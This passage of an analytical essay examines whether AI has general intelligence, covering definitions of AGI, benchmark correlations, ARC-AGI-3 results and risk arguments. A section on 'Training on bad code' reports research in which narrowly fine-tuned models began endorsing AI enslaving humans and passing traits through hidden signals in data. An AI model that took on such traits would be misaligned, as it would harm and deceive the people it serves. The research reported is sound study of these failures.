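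A fixed formula is still useful for comparing one model with its successor. But a score of 57% does not mean that developers have done 57% of the work, and it does not show whether a dangerous system would need the missing abilities.

The arbitrary weights do less harm when the abilities being combined are strongly correlated. Height and arm length are different measurements, but tall people mostly have long arms, so nearly any formula that combines the two will put people in roughly the same order. If a machine's abilities rose and fell together in the same way, a single score would be a fair summary whatever the weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this, saying that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. Although scores on different mental tests tend to go together within our own species, they expect weak correlations in machines,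 partly because animal species differ so much in what they do well.

### Savants and strange intelligence

A system with very uneven abilities is hard to place on a scale from narrow to general intelligence. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, calls such systems savants and counts today's chatbots among them. They can write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they make up facts and tend to agree with whatever the user believes.

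Schneider thinks chatbots already have the kind of general intelligence that dogs and octopuses have. Chatbots combine information from different senses and subjects, and they respond flexibly to new situations. They do not meet the strict, humanlike standard for AGI that she describes, and she doubts that they ever will. Even if developers fixed every weakness, a chatbot would still be far too fast and well read to pass for a normal human, and no company would slow it down just to meet that standard. Such a system could therefore become superintelligent without being an AGI in the strict sense. People who are waiting for a machine that acts just like them as a sign that superintelligence is near may not see one before superintelligence arrives.

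Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree with Schneider but also reject the line itself, because they deny that intelligence has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark. Schneider's view alone is compatible with keeping the line, since climbers can take different routes up a mountain and all pass the three-quarter mark. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also have doubts about the word "savant", because people have long used it to stereotype autistic people. They prefer to call AI "strange intelligence", as opposed to the "familiar intelligence" of things that think like us. An intelligence that behaves as we do is outwardly familiar, but it can still be inwardly strange if it produces that behavior by other means.

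Their main example is image recognition. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that labelled the original correctly will get the altered version badly wrong. One early paper likened such programs to a Potemkin village, a false front with nothing behind it. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed by experiment that the programs were responding consistently to patterns people cannot see. The mistakes look absurd to us because we use different evidence. Optical illusions fool people just as reliably, and nobody takes them as proof that people lack general intelligence.

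Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that sceptics cannot infer from a bizarre mistake that a system lacks general intelligence, because a very capable strange intelligence would make some mistakes that no person would. Nor can enthusiasts infer broad ability from one excellent result. Language models have scored above the human average on IQ tests, for example, but inferring wider abilities from those scores would mistake performance for competence, which Brooks warned against.

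Both lessons are about single results, or a small range of them. Consistent failure or success across many unrelated tasks is evidence of whether a system is narrow. Bar-Hillel's odd move against the MIT chess program exposed a gap in the program's chess, though it revealed nothing about machines in general. One strange error can also be a good reason to keep a system away from a power station, however intelligent it is overall.

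Chilson and Schwitzgebel are less convincing when they predict that people will probably stay ahead of AI at some things for as long as our architectures differ. A machine with a different design will have different strengths and weaknesses, but it could still be better than people even at the things it does worst. Whether it will be depends on future engineering, which the nonlinear view does not help us predict.

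### Which tasks count

The lack of a natural scale helps explain why experts disagree about what AGI is. Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, writes that AI researchers dispute whether the term "means anything coherent at all", although companies and governments are making important decisions based on what they think AGI will involve.

*Unsocial Intelligence* collects rival definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Under OpenAI's charter, AGI means highly autonomous systems that can do most of the work with economic value better than people can. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed a test in which a machine must turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test requires a machine to go into an average American home and make coffee. Researchers at Google DeepMind left physical tasks out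 of their definition, so a system could meet it and still fail Wozniak's test.

According to *Unsocial Intelligence*, better measurement would not solve these disagreements. "Intelligent" is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and praises, as "healthy" does. When people choose the tasks for a definition of AGI, they are partly choosing which kinds of work they value. OpenAI's definition gives no credit for unpaid work, such as raising one's own children.

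Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* notes that the lack of consensus on what counts as AGI makes it hard to interpret claims about its risks. A machine that made a million dollars by trading shares might pose no threat beyond the stock market, whereas one that did most paid work could put millions of people out of a job. Neither result would show that the machine could escape human control. Someone who learns only that AGI is five years away does not know which of these outcomes to expect.

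### The claim that AGI has already arrived

In the February 2026 *Nature* essay *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, four academics (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) argue that current language models have general intelligence by reasonable standards. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They look for breadth, meaning ability in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within each area.

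Chen and colleagues accept that any exact threshold for general intelligence would be arbitrary. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they reason from clear cases instead. People have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator does not, even though it is superhuman at arithmetic. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues think we should judge machines the same way.

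They sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- Expert level: gold medals in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues do not require the third tier, because hardly any human reaches it, and they say that the leading models have reached the first two. In March 2025, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, found that people in a Turing test judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, much more often than they judged the actual humans to be human.

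Much of their case is about what general intelligence does not require. People have it without being perfect or mastering every subject. A machine need not work like a brain to have it. It does not need a body, because Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. It does not need to set its own goals, as an oracle that spoke only when asked could still be intelligent. It can also learn slowly, since someone who takes ten years to become a chess master plays as well as someone who reached the same level in one.

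General intelligence doesn't have to surpass human intelligence either. Chen says that the debate often conflates general intelligence with superintelligence. He and his colleagues agree on this point with critics of the slide from narrow AI results to claims about superintelligence. If Chen and his colleagues are right that AGI is already here, its arrival did not by itself put machines beyond human control.

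### Replies to the *Nature* essay

The philosopher P. D. Magnus complains in *Turing cycles* that the essay by Chen and colleagues slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". He says people adopted "AGI" to name something beyond ordinary AI, and often use it interchangeably with "superintelligence". However carefully the essay separates the two, the term makes readers think of intelligent robots in films. By Stoneham's test, Chen and colleagues are not equivocating, because they say what they mean and give reasons for it. But Macagno's account of how a hearer can be deceived fits the case well, since many people will see only a headline saying that AI has reached human level. Magnus also thinks human-level intelligence is a "grab bag" of abilities, so the answer to the essay's title question is yes in one sense and no in another.

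Two readers on Daily Nous found a shift in the essay's argument. Daniel Story pointed out that the essay defines AGI by the tasks humans can do, but then dismisses the objection that some of those tasks need a body as "anthropocentric bias". Will Conner noted that a disembodied alien on the radio might well strike us as intelligent, but the essay needs to show that the alien would have general intelligence. These are good objections to the argument as written. Chen and colleagues could answer them by restricting their claim to tasks that a person can do at a keyboard, which would be more limited but easier to defend.

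The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to judging intelligence by behaviour alone. In principle, a large enough table could list a suitable reply to every possible message. It would converse perfectly well and have no intelligence. We are right to infer intelligence from what people say, because we know that they have human brains and did not look the answers up. He compares this to shopping for fruit, where a glance is usually enough, but not if you know that many people have spent a long time making convincing fakes.

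Vannacci (2026) makes a related objection in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. Chen and colleagues compare people and language models as if both were black boxes that we can judge only by their outputs. Vannacci replies that engineers built the models and know their operating principle, which is to predict text by statistical optimisation. He thinks this is enough to explain what the models do without supposing that they understand anything. To establish AGI, in his view, someone would have to find behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain.

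This standard is too strict. If neuroscientists explained everything people do in terms of nerve cells, we would not conclude that people had never been intelligent. Vannacci accepts that the inner complexity of language models makes it hard to trace how they reach an answer, so their operating principle is a very incomplete explanation. Maudlin's table is a better objection, because it shows that behaviour could in principle mislead us. But the objection matters less for risk, because a program that breaks into a hospital's computers endangers patients whether it understands what it is doing or looks up each step in a table.

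The same is true of a commenter's objection in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* that language models have far more memory, data and energy than any person. He wrote that comparing the two is like firing a projectile from a huge cannon and announcing that we have achieved flight. That may be a good reason to give the models less credit, but how dangerous they are doesn't depend on whether we call what they do intelligence.

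Another commenter there asked what "it" refers to when people ask whether it is intelligent. A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once, and the line between one system and the next is partly a matter of branding. For risk, it matters in practice whether we compare a person with one copy of a model or with a thousand copies working together.

Chen and colleagues also set aside the view that even people lack general intelligence, calling it coherent but too disconnected from most discussions of AI. Kenny Easwaran, another philosopher commenting on Daily Nous, identified this as the important step. If people have only a collection of particular abilities, as Magnus suggests, then once someone had listed what a model can and cannot do, there would be no further fact about whether it had general intelligence.

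### Mueller's opposite conclusion

Milton Mueller also starts from the lack of an agreed definition and concludes that AGI is "an unscientific myth". The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024) introduced an early version of his argument. According to the final version's abstract, which Neuroscience News reproduces, the myth diverts attention from real policy problems and encourages sweeping and potentially authoritarian controls on information technology. Mueller sees AI as a collection of applications that existing institutions can handle one at a time. Copyright law covers the collection of training data, for instance, and drug regulators can oversee AI in medicine.

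Mueller's argument works best against the idea of a machine with limitless generality. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that no finite thing could achieve every goal in every environment, and note that people could do little at the centre of a star. But they conclude that generality is a matter of degree, which is more plausible than Mueller's conclusion that the concept is a myth. A machine with far less than limitless generality could still do most of what people do. The difference between narrow and general AI can also be real even though "general" is vague.

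Mueller's picture of separate applications suited the technology better when each program had one job. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that machines have been superhuman at narrow tasks for decades without anyone calling them AGI, and that a single system can now work in many more contexts. The same model might advise a doctor, a lawyer and a programmer. A drug regulator can set rules for the doctor's use of it, but has no authority over what the model can do for someone who wants to attack a bank. Mueller's advice is sensible for harms that arise within one industry, but it doesn't cover abilities that a model can apply in all of them.

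### Risk arguments without a single scale

Much of the writing on superintelligence relies on the premise that humans cannot control anything more intelligent than they are. If there is no single scale of intelligence, "more intelligent" is incomplete until the speaker lists the abilities she means. Bostrom's six superpowers, which include strategy, social manipulation and hacking, are one such list. The premise might then become that humans cannot control a system that is better than they are at planning, deceiving people and breaking into computers. This version is clearer and just as alarming, and readers would not mistake it for a claim about chess programs.

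Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument about weights does not show that superintelligence is an incoherent idea. In the invented example above, the ranking depended on the weights because the system was better at one skill and worse at the other. A system that scored 90 and 85 against the person's 50 and 80 would come first under any weighting. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would outrank people on almost any reasonable formula, though Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a machine is much less likely than a savant.

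Some warnings become weaker if intelligence is a list of abilities rather than a single scale. On a single scale, someone who had shown that a machine surpassed humans would not need to show separately that it could outwit a government. With a list, they need evidence for each ability on it, or evidence that the abilities tend to come together. The self-improvement argument also needs restating, along the lines Fodor's commenter suggested.

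Some reassurances become weaker too. The argument that a machine must be far from threatening anyone because it makes mistakes no child would make relies on the linear model as much as the enthusiast's argument does. It treats one low score as a measure of everything else. And if AI never passes through a recognisable human level, a government that plans to act when AGI arrives may never find the right moment.

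Schneider thinks the danger lies in many savant systems connected together. In an interview with Markowitz, she said that superintelligence would emerge from such "megasystems" and not from AGI. Part of her evidence is an OpenAI hide-and-seek simulation in which two teams of programs stockpiled objects to gain an advantage. She accepts that the game was a closed environment, but argues that rival companies' systems will interact in more complicated ways on the internet. They probably will, but it does not follow that they will combine into something more capable than people, and her argument needs better evidence for that step than the simulation provides.

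The right list also depends on what the speaker is trying to show. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) proposes twenty-three constraints on general intelligence and argues that anyone who claims progress on one should have to address the rest. According to the paper, the path to AGI, if there is one, will probably include having a body, learning from a culture and taking part in institutions. These constraints are useful for checking a company's claim that its latest product is a big step towards AGI, but less useful for judging danger, because a program with no body or culture might still be able to shut down an electricity grid.

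## Whether success on one kind of task predicts success on others

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect a machine's abilities to be only weakly correlated. Researchers can now check part of this, because many language models have taken the same tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, took 17 benchmarks in pairs and looked at whether the models that ranked high on one also ranked high on the other. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that two tests put the models in exactly the same order, and 0 that there was no consistent relation between the two orders. Epoch AI found a median of 0.73. Two tests of the same kind, such as two coding tests, had a median correlation of 0.79, against 0.68 for tests of different kinds. (Epoch's notes on its analysis give these two figures the other way round, but they are close either way.)

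These correlations are much stronger than talk of savants would suggest. They do not establish whether getting better at one task makes a system better at others, which is what the defenders most need to know, because they come from comparing models that differ in many ways besides their abilities, such as release date and how much their developers spent.

### One score for each model

Benchmarks wear out quickly. Within a year or two the best models get nearly every question right, and researchers move on to a harder test that the older models never took. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted to compare models across such gaps, so they put every model and every benchmark on one scale. They assume that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

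score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α<sub>*b*</sub>(*C*<sub>*m*</sub> − *D*<sub>*b*</sub>))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise as capability increases. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>) turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 3, the sum in the brackets is 3 × (1.60 − 2) = −1.2 for GPT-4, which gives an expected score of 23%, and 3 × (2.65 − 2) = 1.95 for GPT-5, which gives 88%. On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 0.5 and the same α, GPT-4 would score 96% and GPT-5 nearly 100%, so it would be of little use for comparing them.

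Ho and colleagues knew only the scores, so they used a computer to adjust the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the formula matched 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, as closely as possible. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with the numbers rescaled, and Epoch AI now builds it from 41 benchmarks.

With one number per model, the formula predicts benchmark scores rather well, which it would not do if the benchmarks measured unrelated skills. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for about four-fifths of the variation on average. Its errors follow a pattern, however. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Ho and colleagues say that no single number can fully describe a model, and that they chose one because it was the simplest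 thing to try.

Ho and colleagues' scale is good for ranking models but poor for measuring how far apart they are. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in cleverness as going from 115 to 130. The size of each step depends on the assumptions of the statistical model behind the index. Ho and colleagues found that the leading AI models' scores rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, but a different formula could change that ratio by stretching or squeezing the top of the scale. When they tested their method on simulated histories with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time.

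### Why the scores rise together

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single "general intelligence", or *g*, to explain it. Psychologists usually look for *g* with techniques such as principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between people as possible. This sum is the first component. The second accounts for as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on. In people, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation.

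Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies the same analysis to language models. The first component accounts for about half the variation in scores, and every benchmark contributes to it positively. The second, "Claudiness", is only just distinguishable from chance. It is high for models that are good at operating a computer over many steps but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude.

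Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a much larger first component, 90%, for 19 models on five benchmarks. The models came from different years, and later models beat earlier ones at nearly everything, so a large common factor is expected. He therefore subtracted from each score the value expected from the model's release date. The common factor fell to 77%, so most of it does not come from steady improvement over time.

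Krakauer also thinks the common factor is weakening. On four of the benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 80% among seven models from the next few months. It accounted for 64% among four models after that, when companies had begun training models to reason at length before answering. Krakauer admits that four models are far too few to establish a trend.

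Krakauer finds further signs of specialisation in the scores that remain after removing the common factor, where a model that does unusually well on one test usually does unusually badly on another. This pattern is largely arithmetic, because subtracting a model's overall level from its scores leaves remainders that must roughly cancel out. With five tests of equal weight and remainders of similar size, the correlations between them would average about −0.25 whatever the models were like, and he reports −0.24. The exceptions are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with coding, which suggests at least two groups of skills under the common factor.

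Other researchers have found different numbers of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another that found only one. The number depends on which models and tests the analysis includes.

Even a very large common factor would not show that models have a single general ability. Suppose several companies sell machines that contain separate programs for chess, translation and arithmetic, and the richer companies can afford better versions of all three. If we tested fifty of these machines, their scores on the three tasks would be strongly correlated, and the common factor would mostly measure how much each company had spent. But improving the chess program would not improve the translations.

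Epoch's analyst calls the two possibilities "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at everything. In the contingent case, each ability takes separate work, but developers do all of it because customers want every ability. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. He counts the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent case, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and did not also get exceptional mathematics. He gives more weight to the large sums developers spend on training material for particular industries, though he notes that such training might also carry over to other work.

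Psychologists have had this argument about people for a century. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical pattern called *g*, which hardly anyone disputes, from the claim that *g* causes the pattern. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that tests might correlate only because they draw on overlapping samples of many small mental processes.

A pattern across a population may also describe its individual members poorly. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues, 2020) reports such a mismatch in humans. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) points out that *g* is a feature of the group tested and does not measure how general an individual is, and it proposes a separate measure for that. An agent is fully general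 by this measure if it solves every kind of task up to some level of difficulty, however low that level is. In the paper's illustration, two agents answer the same share of 24 questions correctly, so their average scores don't show that one is more general than the other. The more general agent gets the easy questions right and fails only as they become harder. The other makes mistakes at all levels of difficulty and gets every question in one subject wrong.

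By this measure, an assistant that can do many simple things could be more general than a highly capable specialist. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that greater capability does not always come with greater generality. On a set of letter-series puzzles, for instance, a program was more capable than a person but less general.

The correlations are useful to forecasters whichever explanation is right. If next year's best model is much better at mathematics, it will probably be better at coding too. But if the contingent explanation is right, this holds only while developers have the money and data to keep improving everything, and the correlations give no reason to expect gains on tasks developers neglect. The defenders' premise about broad training needs different evidence, from experiments in which researchers train a model on one kind of task and test it on another.

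### Training on mathematics, testing on everything else

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 publicly available models trained to reason, all strong at mathematics. Most of the models did not carry their gains over to other kinds of task. The training method was the best predictor of whether a model's gains carried over, ahead of its size or design.

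Huan and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with Qwen3-14B-Base, a fairly small language model from Alibaba. They trained it further on mathematics problems only, in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate worked solutions from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was correct. The table gives average scores on three groups of four tests.

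| Tests | Before training | After imitation | After reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, coding, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for the rewarded model on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0.)

Both versions improved at mathematics by similar amounts. The rewarded model also improved on the other two groups, while the imitating model lost more than half its score on the third, where it became much worse at following instructions and spotting false statements.

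Most of the rise in other reasoning comes from one planning test, on which the rewarded model's score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 and the imitating model scored slightly higher. The starting model had learned only to predict text, so some of that jump may come from learning how to answer such questions at all. On the other three tests, the rewarded model gained just under ten points on average. Its coding score rose from 29.7 to 40.6, but its score on medical questions rose only from 37.6 to 40.2.

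Huan and colleagues also found that imitation changed the model's internal representations and choice of words much more than reward did. Reward mainly changed the model's use of words such as "But" and "So", which people use to check or continue an argument. One interpretation is that reward strengthened reasoning habits that are useful in many subjects, while imitation overwrote unrelated abilities.

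So training on one kind of task can cause improvement on others, which the correlations could not show. The effect was partial, it varied between subjects, and a poor choice of method reversed some of it. The model had also already been trained on an enormous amount of text about science, code and medicine, and mathematics training could draw on that knowledge. A program such as AlphaZero, trained only on board positions, has no comparable knowledge, so this experiment does not support an argument that starts from a victory at Go.

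### Training on bad code

Training on a narrow task can also spread bad behavior, not just skill, to unrelated tasks. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, and did so more than 80% of the time. But its answers to harmless questions unrelated to code also sometimes included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology or dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

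Betley and colleagues tried several variations to find the cause. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a security class. They therefore suspect that the model learned the apparent intention behind the answers and applied it in other settings. Weaker models barely showed the effect. In another experiment they trained a model on number sequences full of figures such as 666, and the odd behaviour was strongest when the test questions were formatted like the training examples.

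In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the insecure code, had it generate number sequences, and removed every sequence containing a number with a negative association, such as 187, the section of the California penal code on murder. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misbehave.

Training on insecure code changed the model's answers about history and household problems because the same network produces all its answers. This counts against the common reassurance that training a model for one job changes only how it does that job. But it doesn't show that the model became better at anything, and citing it as evidence that narrow training produces general intelligence confuses a change in behavior with a gain in ability.

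### Tasks nobody prepared the system for

Performance on many familiar tasks gives some information about unfamiliar ones. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) give a mathematical version of this in *On the Measure of a Model*. If tasks are drawn at random from a large collection, results on *n* tasks instead of one tighten the guarantee about performance on further tasks by a factor of roughly √*n*, so sixteen tasks would leave about a quarter of the uncertainty that one task leaves. The guarantee covers only tasks from the same collection, so if all sixteen are exam questions, it does not extend to running a shop.

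The AI researcher François Chollet thinks most tests miss intelligence for a related reason. In 2019 he distinguished skill at a task, which most tests measure, from efficiency in acquiring skills. Developers can produce skill by supplying enough training examples, as they did at Go. A tourist who has studied phrasebooks for ten years may order dinner no better than one who picked up the language in a week, but we would expect the second to cope sooner in the next country. Chen and colleagues, who argued in *Nature* that AGI has arrived, say that slow learning does not rule out general intelligence. Chollet's distinction is still more useful for predicting what a system will do with a new kind of task.

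He built a test, ARC-AGI-1, around it. In each puzzle, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old ones should not help. In the first public competition, in 2020, the winning program solved about 20% by searching through huge numbers of possible rules. Language models did poorly until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason before they answer, made rapid progress.

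Some people then asked whether o3 was AGI. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence (2025)* argued that it was not, partly because the puzzles are of a very particular kind, each with one correct answer determined by a simple rule. Chollet himself had written that the benchmark was "not an acid test for AGI".

By this year his group, the ARC Prize Foundation, no longer fully trusted the first two versions of the test. According to its paper *ARC-AGI-3 (2026)*, a company can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results, until the hidden test puzzles are no longer really new. The foundation believes something like this has happened, intentionally or not. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's number codes for the colours, although nobody had told it the codes or mentioned ARC.

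The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Players aren't told the rules or the goal, so they have to infer both by trying things and observing the results, then plan how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The designers treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. The score depends on how many moves a player takes compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time, so a system that blindly tries everything does badly.

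People could solve all of the games in ARC-AGI-3, but in March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

Part of the difficulty lay in the setup. A language model plays through a harness, a program that shows it the game and passes on its moves, and harnesses differ in how much of the model's earlier reasoning they keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes running the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol with a harness that preserved its reasoning from move to move and condensed the record when it grew long. With this harness, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level using the official harness.

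In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. With a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning, Astra scored 99.9% and cost $19,000 to run instead of $26,000. It used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and developed its own shorthand to track them.

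Many news reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%. TNW, a technology news site, admits that its own first report made the same mistake. Buntz (2026) kept Astra's two results apart in the headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

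The larger number is still legitimate. It seems fair to let a machine remember why it made its last move, since a person playing one of these games would. The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, while the one that allows this memory is closer to what a customer with access to OpenAI's full system would get. Either result is informative as long as the report identifies which harness was used.

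Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, called Astra "a meaningful step change" in a statement that OpenAI published with the launch. But ARC Prize said that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for that was still lacking. The foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Games with a few buttons and a clear end test only a small sample of those skills. The benchmark's name can also mislead, because a headline that an AI has beaten "ARC-AGI" sounds like news that AGI has arrived. A neutral name of the kind McDermott recommended, such as G0034, would avoid this.

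Astra's result is still the best evidence that a machine's success can extend to tasks it has not seen, which is close to what the defenders' premise requires. The strength of this evidence depends on what Astra saw in training. If OpenAI trained it on a very large number of similar games, much of the 62.7% may reflect skill that developers can produce with enough such training. Epoch's analyst suggested comparing models on an unusual and uncontaminated test, but noted that outsiders cannot tell what would be unusual for a model because they do not know its training data. Testing Astra on new games in an unfamiliar style, written after its training ended, would help settle the question.

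The episode should also make sceptics more careful. Anyone who cited the scores below 1% in the spring as proof that language models cannot handle novelty was making the same mistake in reverse, inferring a general inability from failure on one kind of task. That argument failed about six months later. The foundation wrote in its own paper that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were far out of reach. That may still be true, since nobody has shown that a machine that masters new games can also overturn a scientific theory. But the claim now needs evidence from science, because the game results no longer support it.

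### From tests to work

Risk arguments are about what machines could do outside a test. METR, the nonprofit whose study of Anthropic was mentioned earlier, tries to get closer to real work by measuring tasks by how long they take people. If a model has a 50% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, its "time horizon" is one hour.

Ho and colleagues checked whether their capability scores could predict these horizons. They fitted a formula to about 60% of the models that METR had measured and tried it out on the rest:

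time horizon = exp(3.69 × *C* − 4.58)

GPT-4's capability score of 1.60 predicts a horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5's score of 2.65 predicts one of about three hours. The capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in horizons (on a logarithmic scale). So a score based largely on exam-style questions is a good predictor of how long a task a model can complete.

The fit partly reflects when the models were released. METR's measurements run from a 2019 model to recent ones, and Epoch warns that almost any test will rank models so far apart in time in the same order. Individual benchmarks did worse than the combined score, with a median of 62%. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, was worse than useless as a predictor, even though many of METR's tasks involve programming. Few models had taken both tests, so this may be chance, but it suggests that two tests don't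 necessarily agree just because they cover the same subject.

Ho and colleagues extend the trend to forecast a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a range of about two and a half to 30 weeks. METR could not verify such a horizon with its current tasks, which are already near their limit at sixteen hours. Horizons are also easy to misread, because a model with a sixteen-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length. If a project had four such tasks in a row and nobody corrected the mistakes, the model would complete all four about one time in sixteen.

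METR's tasks and Epoch's benchmarks are also limited to work that someone could mark. Ho and colleagues concede that benchmarks often lack realism, lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and cover only a small part of paid work. Scores also vary with the instructions and software used with the model, which may differ from those a customer uses.

Dhar and colleagues go further and argue that tests of "intelligence" fail to predict what users want. They found that models' rankings on the first two ARC benchmarks differed considerably from their rankings on LMArena, a website where people see two answers and vote for the better one. Results on practical tasks, such as picking out names from a text, did not follow the ARC scores either. These findings can be reconciled with Epoch's high correlations. People may vote for an answer because it is pleasant to read, whereas most of Epoch's benchmarks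 have correct answers. Models from the same few months also differ less in overall ability, so particular strengths have more effect on their ranking.

Some conclude that we should measure a model's average performance over a wide range of tasks instead of asking how intelligent it is. This avoids assuming that intelligence is a hidden quantity, but someone still has to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts, so the weights are still arbitrary.

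According to *ARC-AGI-3*, current reasoning models can automate a field if the underlying model has enough knowledge of it and there is an exact way to tell whether an answer is right. Programming and much of mathematics meet both conditions. Running a faulty program, for example, may expose the fault within seconds. That would explain why models have advanced fastest in these fields, and it suggests that their progress there is weak evidence about fields where nobody can check the answers quickly. A new way of teaching children to read, for instance, takes years to judge, and experts may still disagree afterwards about whether it worked.

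## Whether the danger depends on general intelligence

Programming is one of the fields where models have advanced fastest, and a model that can find faults in software can also help someone break into it. If a hospital loses its records in such an attack, the harm is the same whether or not the model could also teach a child to read. So some arguments about AI risk don't require general intelligence, while others require it or something close to it, depending mainly on how bad an outcome the speaker predicts.

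"AI risk" covers at least three outcomes. The first is serious but contained harm, such as a plane crash or a hospital closed for a week. The second is catastrophe, meaning very large and lasting damage, perhaps to whole countries. The third and gravest is permanent loss of human control, after which people could no longer decide their own future or regain the power to do so. Someone who argues from a hacked hospital to the conclusion that machines may take over the world has switched to a different outcome and a different kind of machine.

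### Harm from systems with few abilities

A system with very little ability can do great harm if people connect it to something dangerous. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out that AI built into nuclear weapons could kill millions of people by behaving unexpectedly. They think a flawed and not very intelligent system is more likely to do this than a superintelligent one. Their example is the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which explodes its bombs whenever conditions recorded on a tape are met. The machine needs almost no intelligence to do this. It is dangerous because its builders gave it the authority to set off the bombs, and a more intelligent machine might have been safer.

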